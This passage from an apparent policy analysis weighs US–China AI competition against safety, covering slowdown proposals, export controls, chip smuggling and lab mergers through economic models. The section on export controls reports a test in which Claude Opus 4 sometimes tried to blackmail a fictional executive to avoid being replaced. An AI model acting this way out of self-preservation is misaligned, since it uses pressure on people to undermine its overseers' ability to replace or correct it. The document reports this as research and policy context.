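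He estimated that the testing might cost a company $25 million, based on the budgets of two nonprofits that do similar work. Training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1 percent. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the total to about 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for the demands he expected next, which were outside audits and a way to verify where chips are. The combined 2 percent would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold.

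The loss is also tiny when measured in time. Alexander equated a tenfold advantage with one to two years, so a drop from 10 to 9.8 would shorten the US lead by three to six days. Even if the rules added 20 percent to the expense, ten times his estimate, the loss would be one to two months.

Alexander's estimate is convincing for the rules he described, but under those rules a company pays for a test and then carries on developing AI as fast as it likes. A real slowdown would delay development deliberately, and a company couldn't avoid a six-month wait by spending more on chips. Alexander accepted that later rules might be strong enough to slow American AI substantially, and that the threat from China would then be a relevant objection.

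By November 2026 such rules were under discussion. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of compute that companies devote to making models more capable. In their example, a company that would otherwise devote 64 percent to this moves most of that compute to serving customers and safety research. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

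A year's delay is around a hundred times the loss Alexander calculated, and as long as the catch-up time the AI Futures Project estimated. China would not necessarily catch up, because American companies would still be making progress. A 15 percent share is far above Gan's minimum of 0.86 percent. On Parrack's figures, however, the minimum is about 14 percent, so the United States would lose most of its lead and barely stay ahead. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to arrange something more durable.

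### Does any slowdown hand China the lead?

Thiessen (2026), a critic of pacing, argues in the *Washington Post* column *The AI danger that matters most?* that a freeze would give Beijing the advantage. Among other critics, Leavy calls slowing down "painful self-sabotage", and Croucher concludes that it is time for the United States to accelerate.

A permanent American freeze would let China pass, after about a year on the AI Futures Project's estimate and sooner on less favorable assumptions. The claim that China would pass is much weaker for a short stop. In the six-month example, two months without American progress would close about 30 percent of the gap, leaving the United States ahead. It would also remain narrowly ahead after three months if the lag were only four months and diffusion contributed nothing. The result of a partial slowdown depends on whether American companies still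 outpace China's own research. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, makes a similar distinction, calling it a "blunder" to halt AI and resume later from a worse position, but treating adjustments to its speed as a different matter.

Thiessen's stronger argument comes from Chris Brose, the president of the defense company Anduril. During the Cold War, the United States could have caught up in missiles by building more of them. Brose thinks AI is different because better AI builds better AI, so there is "such a thing as losing a lead that is never recoverable". If he is right, even a small chance of falling behind might be too great a risk to accept.

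Gan's fuller model includes this effect, with research speeding up tenfold over the dangerous period, but the leader can still recover. In one case, the United States stops for three years while China continues at full speed. China passes the American frontier after a year. It then loses the benefit of diffusion, and its own research is too slow to finish before the United States returns. The United States restarts with much more compute than before and reaches the final milestone first, in less than four months.

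This result depends heavily on China being weak at research. If Chinese research ran at 53 percent of the American speed, as Parrack's figures imply, China would finish in under 30 months under Gan's growth assumptions, before a three-year stop ended. Brose is right that a lead could become unrecoverable, but that would take a long stop and a strong rival. His argument also implies that leads should widen over time, whereas the American lead over China has shrunk since 2023. He could reply that AI has only recently begun to contribute much to its own development.

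Leavy also thinks the race can be won in two ways, by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. China already leads in open-weight models, and users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. But his complaint is mostly about the form of the rules. Requirements for inspections, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw the model are hard to apply to something that anyone can download and change. A limit on research speed would not have to include those requirements.

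A commentary in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States can't risk regulating AI because China won't. The figures support that view for rules that delay companies by days or weeks, and for a slowdown of a few months that the government can end early. They don't support a unilateral American stop of more than a year. Even a seven-month stop would be a gamble, because its success would depend on how much of China's progress comes from American work, which nobody has measured.

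## Do export controls buy time for safety?

Export controls can lengthen China's catch-up time, which gives the United States more room to slow down, but they don't make any American developer do so. By Gan's simple formula, ending chip smuggling would raise the catch-up time from about 12 months to 15, and large legal chip sales would cut it to about 8.

### From fewer chips to more time

The safety argument for export controls has four steps. Restricting chip sales leaves Chinese developers with less compute, this slows their research, the American lead grows, and someone in the United States uses the extra months for safety. The Commerce Department, which runs the controls, affects Chinese research and the lead only through the supply of chips. American companies decide how to use the lead, unless Congress decides for them.

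A chip shortage limits research as well as the size of models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its compute for research rather than for training and running the models it offered to the public. A Chinese developer with fewer chips can test fewer methods, so it improves more slowly even if it has enough chips for one large training run.

However, a developer's research speed falls by a smaller percentage than its chip supply. Gan and Parrack both assume that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so a developer with 10 percent fewer chips works about 5 percent more slowly. Gan also shows that when a follower's research speed falls by a small percentage, its catch-up time grows by that percentage of its lag. For a follower six months behind, a 5 percent cut adds about ten days.

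### What supporters claim

Most supporters of export controls base their case mainly on concerns about military power and authoritarian rule. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that the controls served to keep democratic nations "at the forefront of AI development". He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might put more of its talent and industry into military uses. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help make better AI. His stated goal was to stop authoritarian countries "from gaining military dominance". The essay doesn't mention buying time for safety, although Amodei made that argument to ChinaTalk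 in the same period.

The military goal and the safety goal require different uses of the same months. Amodei reasons that a lead becomes lasting if American companies keep using their AI to build better AI. A company interrupts that work when it stops to fix its models.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put more weight on safety in his testimony to a House committee in June 2025. In *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, Clark (2025) called winning the race "necessary but not sufficient" and added that "we have to get safety right". But he defended export controls as a way to limit proliferation, meaning the spread of powerful AI to people who would misuse it or fail to control it. Anthropic had asked DeepSeek's R1-0528 model 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, and the model refused only 4. Two Claude models refused 12 and 13.

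This argument works even if no American company slows down. If Chinese developers take fewer precautions, keeping them behind delays the day when a careless developer has a dangerous model. The argument is stronger for misuse than for accidents. Clark's example of an accident risk was an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. He said "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China", but he also said models from every major developer behaved similarly in tests. Clark asked for government spending on safety testing as a separate measure, so he didn't expect export controls to provide that testing.

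Anthropic's later statements follow the same order of priorities. In December 2025, its head of national security told a Senate subcommittee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that if the United States and its allies stopped both the evasion of export controls and distillation, they might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". It put its claim that a close race discourages safety third, after sections on authoritarian AI and military uses.

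The safety argument for export controls could still be right, but a government that adopts the controls for military purposes has no particular reason to use the resulting lead to slow AI development, and may think that slowing down would waste it.

### How much compute is at stake?

In October 2025 the United States was considering whether to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its B30A chip to China. Nvidia had designed the B30A to deliver about half the performance of its flagship B300 at half the price. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) projected how much compute each country would add in 2026 under different policies.

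In the projection, American chip companies produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s. Three-quarters go to buyers in the United States and the rest to buyers in partner countries. Chinese chipmakers produce the equivalent of 167,000. If no American chips reached China through legal sales or smuggling, the United States would therefore add 31 times as much compute as China.

Smuggling greatly reduces this ratio because China makes so few chips itself. The Institute for Progress assumed that smugglers would take 4 percent of American output, about 276,000 B300-equivalents. Those chips would exceed the output of China's own factories and cut the American advantage to between 11 and 12 times. If China could also buy 45 percent of the chips Nvidia had planned to make, the advantage would fall to 2.4 times, or to 1.7 times if those chips were diverted from other customers. In the most extreme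 case, where all American chip companies sold to China on a large scale, China would add slightly more compute than the United States.

Gan's formula can convert these amounts of compute into months. The table assumes that Chinese developers' research compute changes in proportion to the compute China adds, that research speed rises with the square root of compute, and that China starts six months behind.

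| Policy | Compute China adds in 2026 (B300-equivalents) | American advantage | Catch-up time if diffusion supplies 80 percent of Chinese progress | Catch-up time with no diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No sales and no smuggling | 167,000 | 31 times | 15 months | 10 months |
| No sales, but smuggling | 443,000 | 11.7 times | 12 months | 6 months |
| Large B30A sales | 2.1 million | 2.4 times | 8 months | 3 months |

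In either column, export controls add a few months to China's catch-up time, and the effect is proportionally larger if China depends on its own research. The table probably exaggerates the effect of any one year's policy, because Chinese developers also have older chips. It would be more accurate for a policy that lasted several years.

These months are useful only to a government that can slow all its developers together.

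### Chip sales since January 2026

The US government refused to allow B30A sales and considered allowing sales of an older chip, the H200, instead. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, December 2025) projected that unlimited H200 sales would cut the American advantage in new compute to 1.2–6.7 times, from 21–49 times without sales or smuggling. The upper figures assume that developers make full use of faster, less precise arithmetic that only Nvidia's newer chips support.

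Chip sales to China were limited. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the policy that the United States adopted in January. The Commerce Department would review applications one by one, subject to security conditions, and the chips would incur a 25 percent tariff when they passed through the United States. The department approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Six months later, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

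By August some H200s were reaching China under Chinese import licenses. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's US allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25. She said it was no longer shipping them but gave no reason.

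AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports. By the Institute for Progress' conversion rate, these equal about 158,000 B300s, nearly as much compute as it expected all Chinese chipmakers to produce in 2026. The United States treats Hong Kong as part of China for export controls, so Beijing could apparently bring this compute into use quite quickly by approving the imports.

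(The reported numbers don't fit together well. At 2025 prices of $40,000 to $55,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy only 44,000 to 60,000 H200s. Nvidia may not have counted most of the stored chips as sales to China in that quarter, or the estimate of the stockpile may be too high.)

The American advantage in new compute in 2026 therefore probably stayed much closer to the Institute for Progress' scenarios with a ban than to those with large sales. American policy is only part of the reason, because the United States had allowed H200 sales and the Chinese government kept most of the chips out.

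### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling is hard to measure, and the Institute for Progress extrapolated its estimate from 2024. Another think tank had estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China that year, about 4 percent of American output, and the Institute for Progress applied the same percentage to 2026.

Amodei argued in January 2025 that smugglers could conceal a trade worth $1 billion but would struggle to conceal one worth $10 billion. At about $53,000 per B300, the chips smuggled in the projection would be worth more than $14 billion. Either smuggling is easier to conceal than Amodei thought, or the projection overstates it and the real American advantage is more than 12 times.

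Individual cases suggest that billions of dollars' worth of chips can evade export controls, at least for a while. Anthropic cites federal charges that a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people diverted servers worth $2.5 billion to China. In November 2026, members of Congress were examining whether officials had mishandled an investigation in Singapore involving Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

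Chinese companies have also been able to use American chips by renting them in other countries, because American law controlled the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models in Southeast Asian data centers on chips they couldn't legally have bought for use in China.

The Commerce Department moved to close this loophole in November 2026, a few days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reported that the department said it wanted to stop companies from using "remote computing arrangements" to get around existing restrictions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone supplying advanced chips to a data center now needs a license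 if they know it will provide significant compute to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, less than 1% of the size of the clusters of 100,000 or more that frontier developers use. Data centers linked into one system count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several sites.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there. It took effect on November 19, and data centers that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license. Its effect on Chinese research will therefore take time to appear.

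If the rule on rented chips works, it will be among the most important changes to the controls since 2022, because rented chips can train a model as well as owned ones. Its success will depend on what suppliers know about their customers. A Chinese developer could rent through a company that appears to have no connection with China, and officials would have to trace the real user.

### Distillation, theft and publication

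Chip controls do much less about diffusion, because copying a method or a model takes far fewer chips than developing one.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). According to Anthropic, a developer usually does this by opening thousands of fraudulent accounts with an American company and collecting its model's answers to large numbers of questions. American companies can close suspicious accounts, but the developer can open more, and many of its questions look like those of ordinary customers.

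Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. According to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official's view would fit the AI Futures Project's one-year catch-up estimate, which implies that diffusion supplies most of China's progress. The other view fits the shorter estimates better.

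Chip controls may weaken distillation a little, because a developer still needs compute to train on the answers it collects. Anthropic makes this point. It also wants Congress to state clearly that distillation attacks are illegal, and wants the government to make it easier for American companies to share information about them.

If China stole a model, export controls on chips would limit only how many copies of it China could run. In January 2025, a Biden administration rule created an export category for the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration announced four months later that it wouldn't enforce that rule, and it formally removed the category in the November 2026 rule. Such a category would do little to stop a hacker, so the developers' own security matters more.

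Open publication is the hardest channel to close, because it spreads useful methods among American researchers too. American companies also learn from Chinese publications, and Amodei expected them to adopt DeepSeek's efficiency methods soon after publication.

### Chips or diffusion?

Gan compares the effect of slowing China's own research with that of reducing diffusion. The first two policies in the table represent chip controls, and the last represents better security and stronger defenses against distillation.

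| Policy | Catch-up time | Chance of catastrophe if the United States stops for 12 months | Chance if it stops for as long as it can without losing the lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new policy | 12.0 months | 29 percent | 29 percent |
| Growth of Chinese research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 28 percent | 24 percent |
| Chinese research 25 percent slower | 13.5 months | 28 percent | 24 percent |
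| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 25 percent | 18 percent |

In Gan's model, a 25 percent cut in Chinese research speed lowers the risk by only about one percentage point if the United States still stops for 12 months. The risk falls by about four more points if the United States uses the extra month and a half to stop for longer. Most of the safety benefit of chip controls in the model therefore comes from the separate decision to extend the stop.

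Slowing Chinese research by 25 percent would also require Chinese developers to lose about 44 percent of their chips, if research speed rises with the square root of compute. Gan doesn't estimate what any of these policies would cost or assess whether the United States could carry them out, so the table doesn't show that halving diffusion is the better policy.

The same approach can roughly test Anthropic's hope for a lead of 12 to 24 months. Suppose American developers continue at full speed, while China starts six months behind and gets 80 percent of its progress from diffusion. The gap then settles at a new level, as in the earlier calculation for a leader that slows down.

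Under these assumptions, ending all smuggling would raise the lead from 6 months to only about 6.6. Even if China did no research of its own, the lead would settle at about 7.5 months, because diffusion closes the gap faster as the gap grows. Halving diffusion would eventually double the lead to 12 months, but after one year the lead would be only about 9 months.

If diffusion instead contributes nothing, ending smuggling would slow Chinese progress by nearly 40 percent, and the lead would grow from 6 months to 12 in about 15 months. Anthropic's range is plausible in both cases, but the United States would need strong measures against diffusion to reach it in the first case and could rely on chip controls in the second. Since nobody has measured the share of Chinese progress that comes from diffusion, a government that wants a longer lead has good reason to work on both.

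### Do export controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics argue that export controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually leave the United States with no control. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Serving customers is easier than training a frontier model, but serving them with Huawei chips could free DeepSeek's Nvidia chips for research experiments.

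The Institute for Progress replies that Chinese chipmakers lack production capacity, not customers. Most estimates say that between 5 and 20 percent of the chips Huawei produces are usable, compared with perhaps 60 to 80 percent of Nvidia's. China would also make only enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, for about 275,000 of Huawei's older Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Huawei already sells every chip it can make, so if the United States sold more chips to China, Chinese developers would use them in addition to Huawei's.

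David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, says that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip at the time, the Ascend 950PR, was still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

This reply is convincing for the next year or two but weaker for the longer term, when high prices and guaranteed demand can pay for new factories. The Institute for Progress itself cites a forecast that China's main chipmaker would raise its production for Huawei about 2.75-fold during 2026. Anthropic answers that China's large subsidies for chipmaking began years before the controls. The controls therefore probably didn't create the effort, but they could still have strengthened it.

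Beijing's conduct in 2026 partly supports both sides. The Institute for Progress had expected China to lift its limits on Nvidia imports soon or loosen them, since it would otherwise fall further behind. But Beijing held back hundreds of thousands of H200s, so it evidently values independence more than the Institute thought, or has more confidence in its own chips. It is also promoting domestic chips even when American ones are legally available. Selling China more American chips would therefore slow Chinese chipmaking less than critics of the controls hope.

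Whether export controls help safety depends largely on when the dangerous period comes. If AI surpasses human researchers before 2030, controls that work until then could help even if they lead China to build a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. If governments instead delay superintelligence until 2040, as the AI Futures Project recommends, a Chinese industry that no longer needs American chips could become a serious problem during the slowdown.

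One response is to control chipmaking equipment. The Institute for Progress wants to ban all exports to China of immersion lithography tools, which print the fine patterns on advanced chips, because it thinks China is many years from making competitive ones. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which the United States would sell China chips no better than the best that China already makes in commercial quantities, and would cap the number to preserve the US advantage in total compute. American companies could then compete with Huawei without giving China better chips than it can make. The cap on quantity matters most for how long China takes to catch up, since many weaker chips can replace fewer strong ones.

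### Does scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

DeepSeek surprised many people in January 2025 with a model that was close to the best American ones and apparently much cheaper to train. Some observers concluded that export controls had backfired because the chip shortage had forced the company to find better methods.

Amodei disputed this account. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given capability level was already falling about fourfold a year, which would make DeepSeek's costs roughly normal for the time. DeepSeek also wasn't especially short of chips. It reportedly had 50,000, worth about $1 billion, and Amodei guessed that the major American companies had only two to three times as many. He concluded that export controls weren't the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations.

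Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor that benefits when Chinese developers have fewer chips, so he has a stake in export controls. But he makes a good argument that DeepSeek is poor evidence for the effects of chip scarcity, because it has nearly as many chips as its rivals.

Ending smuggling would cut the new compute that China gets by about 62 percent in the Institute for Progress' projection. By a rough calculation, Chinese developers would need methods about 2.7 times as efficient as the ones they would otherwise have used to make up for this. At Amodei's rate of fourfold a year, that is a little over eight months of normal progress in efficiency. They would also have to keep the improvement from American developers, who have more chips to use it on. The shortage would make better methods harder to find, since researchers need compute to develop and test them.

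A company that can't buy more chips will put more of its best people on improving efficiency, but the gains would probably offset only part of the lost computing power.

### Will American companies spend the lead on speed?

The most important objection for safety is that American companies may use a longer lead to go faster. According to the Institute for Progress, an advantage in compute lets American developers train more powerful models, lets the country support more frontier companies, and lets those companies run more AI systems for their customers. None of these benefits gives safety researchers more time, though they may be good reasons to want the advantage. More frontier companies could also make the domestic race closer, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a closer race leaves the leader with less room for safety.

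Export controls can also speed up American research directly. If factories can't make more chips, each one that Nvidia doesn't sell to China goes to another buyer. In the Institute for Progress' scenario with large sales to China and a fixed supply, American buyers would get about 28 percent fewer new chips than under a ban, so a ban would give them about 39 percent more. By the square-root rule, American research would be about 18 percent faster if its total compute also grew by 39 percent.

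If American companies get the chips that China can't buy, dangerous AI would arrive sooner unless those companies deliberately held back. The national lead would grow because China slowed down and the United States sped up, but only the Chinese slowdown adds time before anyone reaches a dangerous capability. Amodei made a similar distinction in 2025 when he wanted much of the lead to come from export controls. His reasoning holds if chip factories can expand to meet demand, because the controls would slow China without giving American companies extra chips.

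Supporters of the controls can rightly answer that it is better to have the option to slow down, since any later slowdown would be riskier if China needed several fewer months to catch up. But the option only helps if American companies use it before they reach dangerous capabilities. If they get there at full speed while the controls are still holding China back, the added months will have led to no extra safety work.

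### What would show that the time went to safety?

Good measures of whether export controls buy time for safety would be the share of compute that goes to capability research, the time between finishing a model and releasing it, and how often a company delays training because safety work isn't ready. A larger safety budget wouldn't be enough evidence, because export controls can leave American companies with more chips. A company could then spend more on safety while using a smaller share of its compute for it and developing models faster.

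Researchers would also have to show that the national lead caused the change. Epoch AI found that Chinese models were between 4 and 14 months behind American ones from 2023 to 2025. If a longer lead encourages caution, American companies should have tested their models for longer when China was 14 months behind than when it was 4. A fair comparison would have to account for the fact that newer models are more dangerous and need more testing, regardless of how far behind China is.

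Changes in export policy offer another test. The Commerce Department made chip sales easier in January 2026 and restricted rented compute in November. Evaluators with access to company records could check whether managers changed their schedules in response. The most convincing record would be a plan, written before the decision, that allowed two more months of testing because the company now expected China to take two months longer to catch up. Evidence that a company shortened its tests after an unexpectedly good Chinese release would also support the theory, because it would show that the company's lead over China affects how much care it takes.

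The slowdowns of 2026 don't show that export controls buy time for safety. Anthropic announced its six-week delay 11 days after the new rule on rented chips took effect, but Amodei said the reason was the need for better alignment and security. He also compared the six weeks with the American lead over China, so he may have thought the lead left room for the delay. But the lead hadn't grown, and OpenAI's pauses followed dangerous behavior by its own agents. Crediting export controls with any of this time would require evidence that these companies would not have slowed down if China had been closer.

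## Would merging the leading firms turn the national lead into safety time?

If the leading American developers merged, their nearest rival would be Chinese, and the merged project could stop development for as long as China needed to catch up. That would take roughly seven to twelve months, whereas a company that stopped alone in autumn 2026 would have about two months at most. But the project's owner would still have to want to use that time for safety, and China might catch up sooner by pooling its own chips.

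In the three-firm example, merging A and B would raise the margin from 2 months to 7, as long as no other American firm was close behind. B's owners would also have less reason to object to a stop, since they would have a stake in the leading project.

### Two early versions of the idea

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that only a "healthy lead" over authoritarian countries would leave a margin of error for safety. Another essay, *IV. The Project*, argues that Western labs that wanted to "spend some of our lead" on safety would have to coordinate, because competition could push all of them to race. Aschenbrenner doubted that regulation could coordinate them, because he expected the situation to change every week once AI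 was rapidly improving itself.

Aschenbrenner predicted that a government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, calls this the largest peacetime nationalization in American history, but he expected something more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, perhaps a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government.

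The idea soon reached Washington, where the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) drew on more than 100 interviews to examine how the government could set up and secure such a project. No merger has followed. Gan notes that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord in September 2026 as six separate companies.

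*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a different route. In one of its two endings, the president makes several trailing American companies sell most of their chips to the leader. The leader's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent, and the company uses its larger lead to slow down and rebuild its models to be safer.

*AI 2027* was a forecast, and the AI Futures Project, which published it, now puts more emphasis on rules. Its August 2026 proposals start with domestic regulation, and the research cap that Larsen and Dean proposed in November would leave the companies separate.

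### Does the number of developers matter?

In Gan's model of racing labs, two labs get through the dangerous period in 27.7 months with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Three labs take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance, and four or five take 14.6 months, with an 81 percent chance.

Labs go faster when there are more of them, for two reasons. Each has more rivals to take the prize from, and each takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates. The second reason depends on an assumption Gan makes for convenience, that the industry as a whole is equally dangerous at a given speed however many labs it has. Under that assumption, each lab carries half of the danger if there are two labs and a quarter if there are four.

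Gan also considers the case in which each lab carries a fixed danger of its own, so each additional lab adds to the total. The danger a lab takes into account is then the same however many labs there are, and only the prize can make it hurry. With two labs, finishing a month early raises a lab's expected payoff by 2.25 percent by improving its odds of winning the prize. The gain is 2.5 percent with three labs and falls back to 2.25 percent with five, because a small head start matters less when a lab has many rivals.

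The table compares the two assumptions. The one-lab figures, and all the fixed-danger figures except those for three labs, are approximate calculations from Gan's formulas.

| Labs | Months, if total danger is constant | Chance of catastrophe | Months, if each lab's danger is fixed | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 69 | 6 percent | 55 | 4 percent |
| 2 | 27.7 | 53 percent | 20 | 56 percent |
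| 3 | 18 | 75 percent | 18 | 75 percent |
| 4 | 14.6 | 81 percent | 19 | 83 percent |
| 5 | 14.6 | 81 percent | 20 | 87 percent |

Risk rises with the number of labs in both cases, but the time gained by merging differs greatly. Merging three labs into two adds almost ten months if total danger is constant, but only about two months if each lab's danger is fixed. In the second case, the merger makes the world safer mostly by leaving fewer dangerous systems, while the remaining labs go nearly as fast as before. Only the final merger, from two labs to one, adds years under both assumptions, because a single lab has no rival to take the prize from and so can't gain it by hurrying.

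These figures leave out China. If a Chinese developer limited the delay to 12 months and total danger is constant, a single American lab's chance of catastrophe would be 47 percent, not much better than the 53 percent for two racing labs. It would be about 19 percent if each lab's danger is fixed instead. The Chinese developer's own systems would add to all of these risks. So the value of the last merger depends largely on how long the national lead is and on whether five frontier projects are more dangerous than one big one.

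### A fixed pool of resources

In Gan's model, a merger removes a lab along with its chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead assumes that firms share a fixed pool of resources. Each firm divides its share between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes disaster less likely but delays the firm's AGI. When more firms share the pool, they put more of it into speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and be more dangerous.

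This assumption is closer to what would happen to the chips in a real merger, since the merged project would keep them. It also lets a merger increase safety research, which Gan's model holds at a fixed share of compute. But a company that enters the real race can raise money and order more chips, so total compute isn't fixed. Gan's version allows for this.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find a critical number of firms above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. With fewer firms, each expects to gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

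Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below this critical number. Below it, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms put some of them into safety. Dziuda therefore favors both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A government that handed out more compute while many firms were still racing could make AGI more dangerous.

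### Could two firms hold back without merging?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that firms sometimes have enough reason to slow down on their own. In their model, two firms choose how fast to improve their AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm's AI advances beyond what is safe, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

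Suppose that profits grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 4 percent if both keep pace with safety. Racing then adds 6 percentage points of growth a year. The two firms together do better by racing as long as the yearly risk of disaster from racing is under 6 percent. Above that, they do better by keeping pace with safety, but each still has to trust the other to do the same.

Fudenberg and Koh find that at low risk the firms can only race. At high risk they can only follow a slower pattern, in which the leader goes somewhat past the safe level and waits there while the follower catches up. At intermediate risk either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to maintain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. AI companies do hide their newest models, which counts in favor of a merger, since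 it would put all the models under one management.

The same calculation shows a limit to what a merger can do. A single owner of both firms in the example who cared only about profit would still race whenever the risk was under 6 percent a year. The harm to the public from a catastrophe would far exceed the lost profits, but the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model ignore that harm, and a privately owned merged company could too.

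Competition can lead firms to release AI earlier or later. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, compare competing firms with firms that maximize their joint profit. Competing firms may release AI too early to gain the advantage of being first, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait to learn from a rival's experience, and a merged company would have no rival to wait for. Because American companies are so close together, early release seems the more pressing problem.

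### What happens if China pools its compute?

A merger would also affect how fast American research could go. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China had about 15 percent. But it argued that a country's progress depends on how much compute a single project has. Google had about 15 percent of the world total, OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek had barely 1 percent.

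In *AI 2027*, China starts to combine its chips in 2026 and puts 10 percent of the world's compute into one national project. The United States as a whole has five times as much compute as China, but its leading company has 15 to 20 percent of the world total, only 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, the company's research would be only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as China's at equal capability. If the United States pooled two-thirds of its chips, the same share as China, its project would have 50 percent of the world's compute and its research would be about 2.2 times as fast as China's.

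Parrack's more recent estimate that the United States has nine times as much compute as China makes an American merger look less necessary for staying ahead. At that ratio, any American company with more than a ninth of the country's compute has more than all of China. The leading company in *AI 2027* has at least a fifth, which would be at least 1.8 times the Chinese total.

The bigger danger from Chinese pooling is to the time available for a stop. In the earlier example with a six-month lag, where diffusion supplies 80 percent of Chinese progress, China takes 12 months to catch up. If its best developer had three times as much compute, its own research would go about 1.7 times as fast, and it would catch up in about 9 months. With ten times as much, the difference between DeepSeek and the national effort in the scenario, it would need only about 6. Without diffusion, catch-up times would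 fall from 6 months to about 3.5 or 2. (Some larger Chinese companies already have more chips than DeepSeek, so the tenfold case is extreme.)

Pooling American compute could also let the United States speed up now and pause for longer later, as Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out. Suppose separate American companies would reach a dangerous level of AI in 24 months and China in 30. The Americans could pause for 6 months just before that level. If pooling made American research 1.5 times as fast, they would get there in 16 months and could pause for 14. Dangerous AI would arrive after 30 months in either case, but pooling would give researchers 8 more months with the models that immediately precede it.

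This could be a real benefit, since Forethought thinks safety work is especially valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence. But it's also a gamble, because if the merged project didn't pause, dangerous AI would arrive 8 months earlier than without the merger. China would probably also move faster than in this example, because it could copy from better American models.

### The case against a single project

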